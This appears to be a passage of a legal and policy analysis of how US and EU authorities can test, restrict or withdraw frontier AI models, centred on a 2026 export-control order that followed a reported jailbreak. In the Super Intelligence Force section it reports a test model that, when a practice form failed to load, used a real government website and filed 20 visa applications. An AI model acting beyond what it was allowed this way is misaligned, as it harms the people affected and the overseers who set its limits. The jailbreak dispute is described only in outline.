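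Based on what is public so far, the claim seems plausible for White House requests about who may have a model, but poorly supported for CAISI's testing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). They promised "four layers of controls and audits". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the main passages.

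Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

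The Accord includes training, so it applies at an earlier stage than the June order, and it would cover accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But it does not say what the board committee must do if an auditor finds something serious. The committee could halt the model, if the company's rules allow it, or note the report and take no further action.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the Accord creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or require companies to publish the results. A court would have little to enforce, because the Accord is not a statute and doesn't look like a contract. The government gave nothing in return, and the companies promised no particular person anything definite, as a contract would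 normally require. A judge would also struggle to measure whether controls are "robust".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might be able to enforce the Accord indirectly. It can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees this as giving the Accord some legal force. But the FTC would have to show that the company had misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Its normal remedy is an order about future conduct, with fines if the company breaks it.

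Such orders can occasionally cover a model. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models built with the photos of users it had misled. That case was about how the company had used people's data. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a company that trained a dangerous model on lawful data and merely neglected its audits, and it would probably act long after the release.

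The Cato Institute also asks what would happen to a new developer that never signed, and whether a good audit would protect a company from government action. It worries that officials could punish a broken promise with export controls instead of a lawsuit. The worry seems reasonable, because vague promises combined with strong unrelated powers give officials a lot of discretion.

The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report published by iDNES.cz on 4 December, says that after another meeting with the government they agreed to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The White House said the independent oversight was due to begin with a committee meeting by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to notice a broken promise, but the penalty for breaking one is still embarrassment.

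### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of officials, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The committee has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

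Accounts differ on when the 120 days began. They end on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) puts the end at 12 February, counting from 15 October, when the group held its first official meeting and adopted its charter.

Its first case came from an accident at Anthropic. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

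The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the Force can't create a legal duty by announcement, and its demand carries no penalty. Michael is now designing a system through which developers would tell officials about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Hoefer adds that on 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance, also voluntary, on preparing for and responding to incidents during training.

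MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting for developers. Clayton said on 17 October that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat". The president might not need new legislation to require reporting. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but he could try something similar if Congress has kept the necessary parts of the act in force.

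The tasks that officials have described for the Force do not include a power to stop models. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. It did commission a study from the president's science advisers, and one of the study's three subjects, "model control and accountability", is broad enough to include such a power. The Force is also reviewing how the government could respond to incidents under its existing authority. Given how the Commerce Department used an export law in June, this review may matter more than any request for a new statute.

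The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's main job as coordinating criminal and civil cases, especially those involving misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force will also advise on legislation, but only on proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation".

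### A bill to make CAISI permanent

No statute establishes CAISI, so a Commerce secretary could close it or change its role, much as British ministers could with AISI. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

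Obernolte himself called that sum "insufficient". He proposed amendments to authorise $100 million a year and remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, Roll Call reports. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress still has to vote the money each year.

The bill had not become law by early December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report of 24 November, says House Republicans hoped to pass a bill establishing CAISI before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. That version would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its figures differ from the first bill's, so it may be the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's broader bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, which combines a statutory CAISI with rules for developers and limits on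 state AI laws.

Time is short, and the sponsors may stop working together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so she now has less reason to compromise. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump is president.

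Legislation of this kind would protect CAISI's existence and probably its budget. The terms reported from the science committee cover the centre's funding, staff and name, but would not let it demand a model for testing or delay its release. Another bill, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST write more standards on protecting models from theft and on using AI for cyber defence. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes those standards as voluntary too. Members of Congress have proposed powers to shut down a model in separate bills, such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

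## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a binding order, backed by criminal penalties, and two frontier models went offline worldwide. Neither AISI nor CAISI can issue such an order. The department relied on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. It is doubtful whether that law covers the use of a chatbot, and no court has decided the question.

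### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that Anthropic planned to offer it only to a select group of large companies at first.

The government had examined Fable beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

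At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. News Times (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A customer's lawsuit later claimed Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

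The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. A developer that had verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, acknowledges that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But the penalties are enough to explain it, because a wilful breach of the export control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison.

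Anthropic's technical staff began talks with officials at once and met them almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly eased the order in a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed under the original restrictions and unavailable to the public for another four days. This makes some sense, because officials can vet a list of organisations but not the public.

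Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. No statute gives the department a say in how a developer releases a model to Americans, but the department could ask for a say while it controlled the licence.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide the next day, in Anthropic's chatbot and its tools for programmers, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). RANE (2026) notes that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would now go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence either, but Anthropic had never put it on general sale, so the withdrawal only let the company choose the model's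 customers itself again.

Lutnick wrote on X that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests prior approval, which the White House says it does not practise.

### Two accounts of the weakness

Lutnick warned in his first letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but he gave no evidence for this risk. Anthropic understood from officials that the specific worry was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Both sides accept that somebody got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much this mattered and how Anthropic responded.

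The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and, by Sacks's account, it refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Reddie writes that an Amazon researcher's finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

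Anthropic calls the weakness narrow. Its staff reviewed a demonstration and saw the model identify a few minor, known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic added that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

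Amazon had money at stake in Anthropic's success, so it had little reason to invent a problem, but it also develops its own models and is not an independent evaluator. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. He also mentions a report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. If the report is right, it would explain Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does.

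Some of the disagreement is about what should justify controlling a model. Hoefer distinguishes two reasons. One is that the model lets an adversary do something new. The other is that it has a dangerous ability, whether or not other models on the market have it too. Anthropic's defence assumes that only new dangers count. Acting only on new dangers keeps controls rare, but officials may act too late, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. Controlling every model with a dangerous ability avoids this problem but would cover nearly every frontier model.

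If the government was following the broader approach, it did so unevenly. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking capabilities. Later that month it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, but did not order it to.

The outcome of the dispute doesn't settle who was right. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added safeguards. Sending routine coding work to an older model is a broad fix. Anthropic may have chosen it because the fault was serious, or because it was willing to inconvenience some programmers to get its product back. Neither side has published enough for outsiders to tell whether the fault was serious.

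### How an export law came to cover a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls on goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover intangible items as well as physical goods, so emailing a controlled blueprint to a colleague in Berlin is an export.

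BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence for a given item and destination. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced models to this list, but BIS under President Trump rescinded that rule in May 2025, so Lutnick had no convenient entry to use.

The regulations let BIS impose licence requirements beyond those on the list. It can write to a single company to say that a particular item now needs a licence because of who might receive it or how they might use it. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations. The letter can be confidential and take effect on arrival, and BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

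Lutnick cited two provisions, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers exports for military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which intelligence use the models would serve.

His most likely justification is diversion, in which a buyer in a friendly country passes an item on to a hostile one. BIS worries about this with chips, and Lutnick said in his second letter that the department had evaluated "diversion risks". An account with an online service is even easier to pass on than a chip. But an American can lend out an account as easily as a Canadian can, and the diversion argument would also support a worldwide ban on almost anything a Chinese intelligence service might want.

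The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress questioned its use in a letter to Lutnick (US House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the law requires before the government treats something as an emerging technology. An "is informed" letter is fast because it skips such steps, and the members asked what authority allowed Lutnick to skip this one.

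The deemed-export rule extended the order to people inside the United States. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawful permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a file of controlled model weights in San Francisco, Anthropic has exported the weights to India. Rozenshtein points out that a rule like this could bar some of the researchers the company needs to fix the fault.

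It would apparently have barred AISI's testers as well, since a British government body is also foreign.

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

The argument so far depends on Anthropic having exported something to its users. But the users received only answers, and the weights stayed on a server. Whether this was an export depends on what the government was controlling, and Rozenshtein considers the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model as possibilities.

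The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But controlling the weights alone would have affected only the foreign employees who handle them and left the public service running.

The case for controlling outputs is more inventive. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using certain items, including some hacking tools. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer might itself be an export, and the user has plainly received it. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. Most chatbot answers also contain nothing that the regulations control. Rozenshtein argues that to justify banning the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous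 answers, so the dispute over the jailbreak mattered legally as well as technically.

Lutnick's order was so broad that it needed the remaining theory, that access to a model is an export even if the user learns nothing sensitive. BIS's past statements count against that theory. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use from abroad, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover such use. But legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, so this evidence is not conclusive.

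The government's best reply is probably that rivals could distill the models. A rival laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, and so gain much of the original's ability without access to the weights. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this, so denying the danger would be awkward for it.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

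The comparison is good but imperfect, because the regulations explicitly make an exclusion for object code and nobody has made a similar choice about models. Distillation may also cost little compared with what the original developer spent, but it takes a very large number of questions, so it is a better reason to cut off bulk users than to cut off a Canadian programmer with one account.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. This seems less promising, because selling access to a program differs from publishing it, and because the company would have been claiming wide dissemination while also arguing that it had released the model to no one.

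The order had a strong legal basis as applied to foreign employees who could handle the weights, but a weak one as applied to the public, who made up nearly all of the people it affected. That weakness didn't matter in June, because Anthropic complied the same evening. A company that wanted to resist would also find it harder than usual to go to court, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies. It would have to show that officials had exceeded their authority altogether or breached the Constitution.

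### What the head of export controls told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement. His explanation didn't answer the question about emerging technologies, which concerned a different process.

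Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, CAISI.

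Kessler's answer is the best public evidence that CAISI's work contributed to the order. It suggests that CAISI assesses models and BIS decides what to do about them. But it doesn't show what CAISI found, whether its staff had examined the jailbreak before 12 June, or whether they recommended any restriction. Kessler also said that the government independently assesses frontier models, but that would be true even if CAISI had tested Fable only before its launch. If the person close to Anthropic was right about the government's approval, the earlier tests had supported release, and the new information came from Amazon.

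Congress does not seem to have received a fuller answer. In a letter of 3 August 2026, five US senators were still asking which agencies evaluate models, which ones decide, and what role CAISI plays. Hoefer had noted in June that no published standard links CAISI's assessments to consequences. Lutnick could apparently have issued the order regardless of what CAISI had found.

Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the June executive order's voluntary pathway. An official with power over developers had thus publicly linked that power to their cooperation. This is stronger evidence of compulsion than anything in CAISI's testing agreements, although Kessler was answering a general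 question and did not threaten any particular company.

His statement also has a legal gap. The provision Lutnick used requires a risk of military-intelligence use abroad, and a developer doesn't create that risk by declining a voluntary review. BIS would need another reason for a letter, or would at least have to state one.

Members of both parties disliked the procedure. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

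The five senators worried about the effect on customers, since a business that can lose a model within hours, for reasons it can't read, has cause to consider a Chinese alternative. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order. That is weak evidence that customers are changing what they buy, but the senators' general point seems right.

### Whether another federal power would fit better

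The International Emergency Economic Powers Act suits an online service better than export control does in one respect. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But Harvard Law Review considers this route even weaker legally than export control. Congress has barred using the act against "informational materials", which may well include a model and its answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

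The essay looks at an existing emergency that Trump declared in 2019, in Executive Order 13873, over foreign threats to American information technology. That order was designed for technology coming into the country, so it would be an odd basis for stopping Anthropic, though it would suit a Chinese model much better. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the same authority to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

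The Defense Production Act mainly lets the president make companies supply things. The president can require them to put defence orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act to force the company to provide Claude without those limits, which is roughly the opposite of stopping a model.

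The power to allocate facilities could conceivably interrupt a training run if a president took over a data centre's computers for defence work. But the president would need a use for the computers. Taking them only to prevent the creation of a dangerous model would be hard to reconcile with an act about production.

Hegseth also carried out his other threat, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Formal designations followed in March under two separate procurement laws, and the resulting lawsuits have so far had different outcomes.

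Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the designation under one law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, was unlawful, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. The judge found that the ban on contractors went beyond what the statute allowed, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

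On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a system built on Claude might fail to act when needed, because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law with sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

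Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

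Whoever wins, these laws control what the government and its contractors buy. A designation can cost a developer a lot of money, but it does not stop the public from using a model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 three months after the Pentagon's notices.

None of these powers clearly allows the federal government to stop an American company from training a model in the United States. Export control comes closest. An "is informed" letter about an unfinished model's weights could bar foreign engineers from working on them, which would badly slow a laboratory that employs many. Its American staff could still finish the model and use it internally. Anthropic's American employees could likewise lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 under the June order. BIS has more influence over training in other countries because it can refuse export licences for the chips needed.

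### Free speech, and a lawsuit that ended early

A licence requirement for software can also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that such a scheme must provide a prompt decision and quick review by a judge. Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice".

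The closest precedent is a case about encryption software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export it, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his source code. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled for him in 1999. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. The courts therefore left the constitutional limits of export licensing for software unsettled.

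Fable is also a harder case than Bernstein's program. Bernstein wanted to publish something he had written, whereas Anthropic sells a service whose answers nobody has written in advance. The government could argue that it was controlling what the model does, such as helping someone break into a network, and not the ideas it conveys. That argument is fairly strong for instructions that work as a hacking tool, but much weaker for Fable's other output, which the order also cut off. Foreigners abroad generally can't invoke the First Amendment, but Anthropic can, and so can Americans who want to read the answers.

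Anthropic might also have argued that the order was retaliation, as it did over the supply-chain designation. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and presented it as vindicating the Pentagon's break with the company. But officials could cite a reported security fault, they asked OpenAI to hold back a model in the same month, and they lifted the order within three weeks. On the public evidence, retaliation would be harder to prove here than in the California case, where the judge found that the government's stated security rationale had largely collapsed.

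Anthropic never sued over the export order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada who lost access to Fable. It sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to set the order aside and calling the harm "existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials, which would have brought the free-speech question before a judge.

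Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he was suing because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. But *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case once it had its model back. *Legion Legaltech v. United States* ended without a ruling on the legal theory, so the Commerce Department can use that theory again. The next case may well end the same way, because the developer will usually prefer a quick settlement to a precedent, and once it settles, its customers no longer have a reason to sue.

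### Anthropic's case for a power to block

Anthropic objected to the order, although it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay on AI policy published days before the letter arrived. In the passages that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment shows unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement of 12 June, the company said that the power should come from a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

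Lutnick's order met few of these conditions. It came by private letter, the evidence was verbal, and the outside assessment apparently came from one of Anthropic's investors. Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect, although Sacks says officials gave it a chance to fix the fault beforehand. The senators and Rozenshtein also want Congress to write proper rules.

Anthropic's position is partly self-interested. It already spends heavily on safeguards, so a rule that made its competitors do the same would cost it relatively little. It is also easier for a company to support a blocking power in general than to accept its use against its own product. Neither point makes Anthropic's conditions wrong, and they are close to what a developer would get from a regulator in most other industries.

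Fair procedure alone would not have resolved the June dispute, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a particular jailbreak was dangerous. Other developers facing a ban would probably dispute the facts too. Someone independent would have to reproduce the fault, compare the model with others already on sale, and report within days. Requiring a full hearing before officials could act would leave a truly dangerous model online in the meantime, but if they could act at once, the developer would need a quick review. Fable had been on sale for only three days before it lost 18 days of business.

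## The EU AI Office: evaluation joined to enforcement

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a frontier model from the EU market, and its AI Office can first test the model without the developer's consent. AISI can do neither. The Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026 and has so far publicly used only the mildest, the power to demand information. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a model that is still in training or used only internally, because the relevant passages of the Act support different answers.

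### Which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, but only the European Commission can enforce its rules for providers of general-purpose models. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and it can produce language or turn text into images or video.

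Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High impact capabilities are presumed if training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

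A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above it in 2023, so every current frontier model very probably is too.

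A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk despite the compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy. A small model distilled from a larger one might also be dangerous well below 10^25, and the Commission would then have to designate it individually.

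Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Recital 112 in Hannes Snellman's copy of the act. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose.) Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they will often know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

Article 55 gives the provider four duties. It must test the model, including by attacking it, and it must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Commission expects providers to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking,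 harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

None of this amounts to prior approval. The provider tests its own model and can release it without waiting for the Commission's agreement.

Most large developers show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes down in advance how much risk it will accept, assesses each model against that limit and reports the result to the AI Office. The developer also promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is close to a rule for stopping a model, but the developer sets the limit and decides whether a model has crossed it.

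OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to an October 2026 report on the Arabic news site Arab48. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Refusing doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55, which requires companies that haven't signed the Code to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

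### From a suspicion to an evaluation

Suppose an American developer sells a model in Europe, and outside researchers find that it gives novices usable help with growing a dangerous virus. The case might begin with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a simple majority of the members must agree, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are full.

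An alert must identify a contact at the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons. It does not oblige the Commission to act. Before using its powers, the Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can also act without an alert, for example after a complaint from a company that has built the model into its own product.

The next step is usually a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the provider's safety documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. The provider has to reply. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for misleading answers. If the scientific panel wants information from a provider, it has to ask the Commission to send the request.

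If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. This second ground suits the virus case better because the AI Office would not need to show that the developer had broken a rule.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out the details in July 2026. The Commission's testers can demand the model weights, the source code, access to the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can make the provider switch off logging so that it doesn't learn what they asked the model. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, presumably including the model's safeguards. AISI relies on the developer's goodwill to remove such constraints.

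The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. This sensibly guards against subtle pressure from clients, but it may rule out some of the most experienced people, since private evaluators often work under agreements with developers. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment.

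### The demand to restrict, withdraw or recall

Article 93 gives the Commission the power to stop a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that fails to comply can face a fine, so the request is in effect a binding order.

The act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. For those systems, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall applies to copies that customers already have. If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, the two measures have much the same effect, because the developer can block European customers' access. The rules still apply to a systemic-risk model whose weights are published under an open licence, but a recall would not remove copies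 that people had already downloaded.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The article sets no such condition for a recall, so on a literal reading the Commission needs more evidence to demand a better safety filter than to remove the model altogether. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The Commission would therefore be wise to complete an evaluation before recalling a model.

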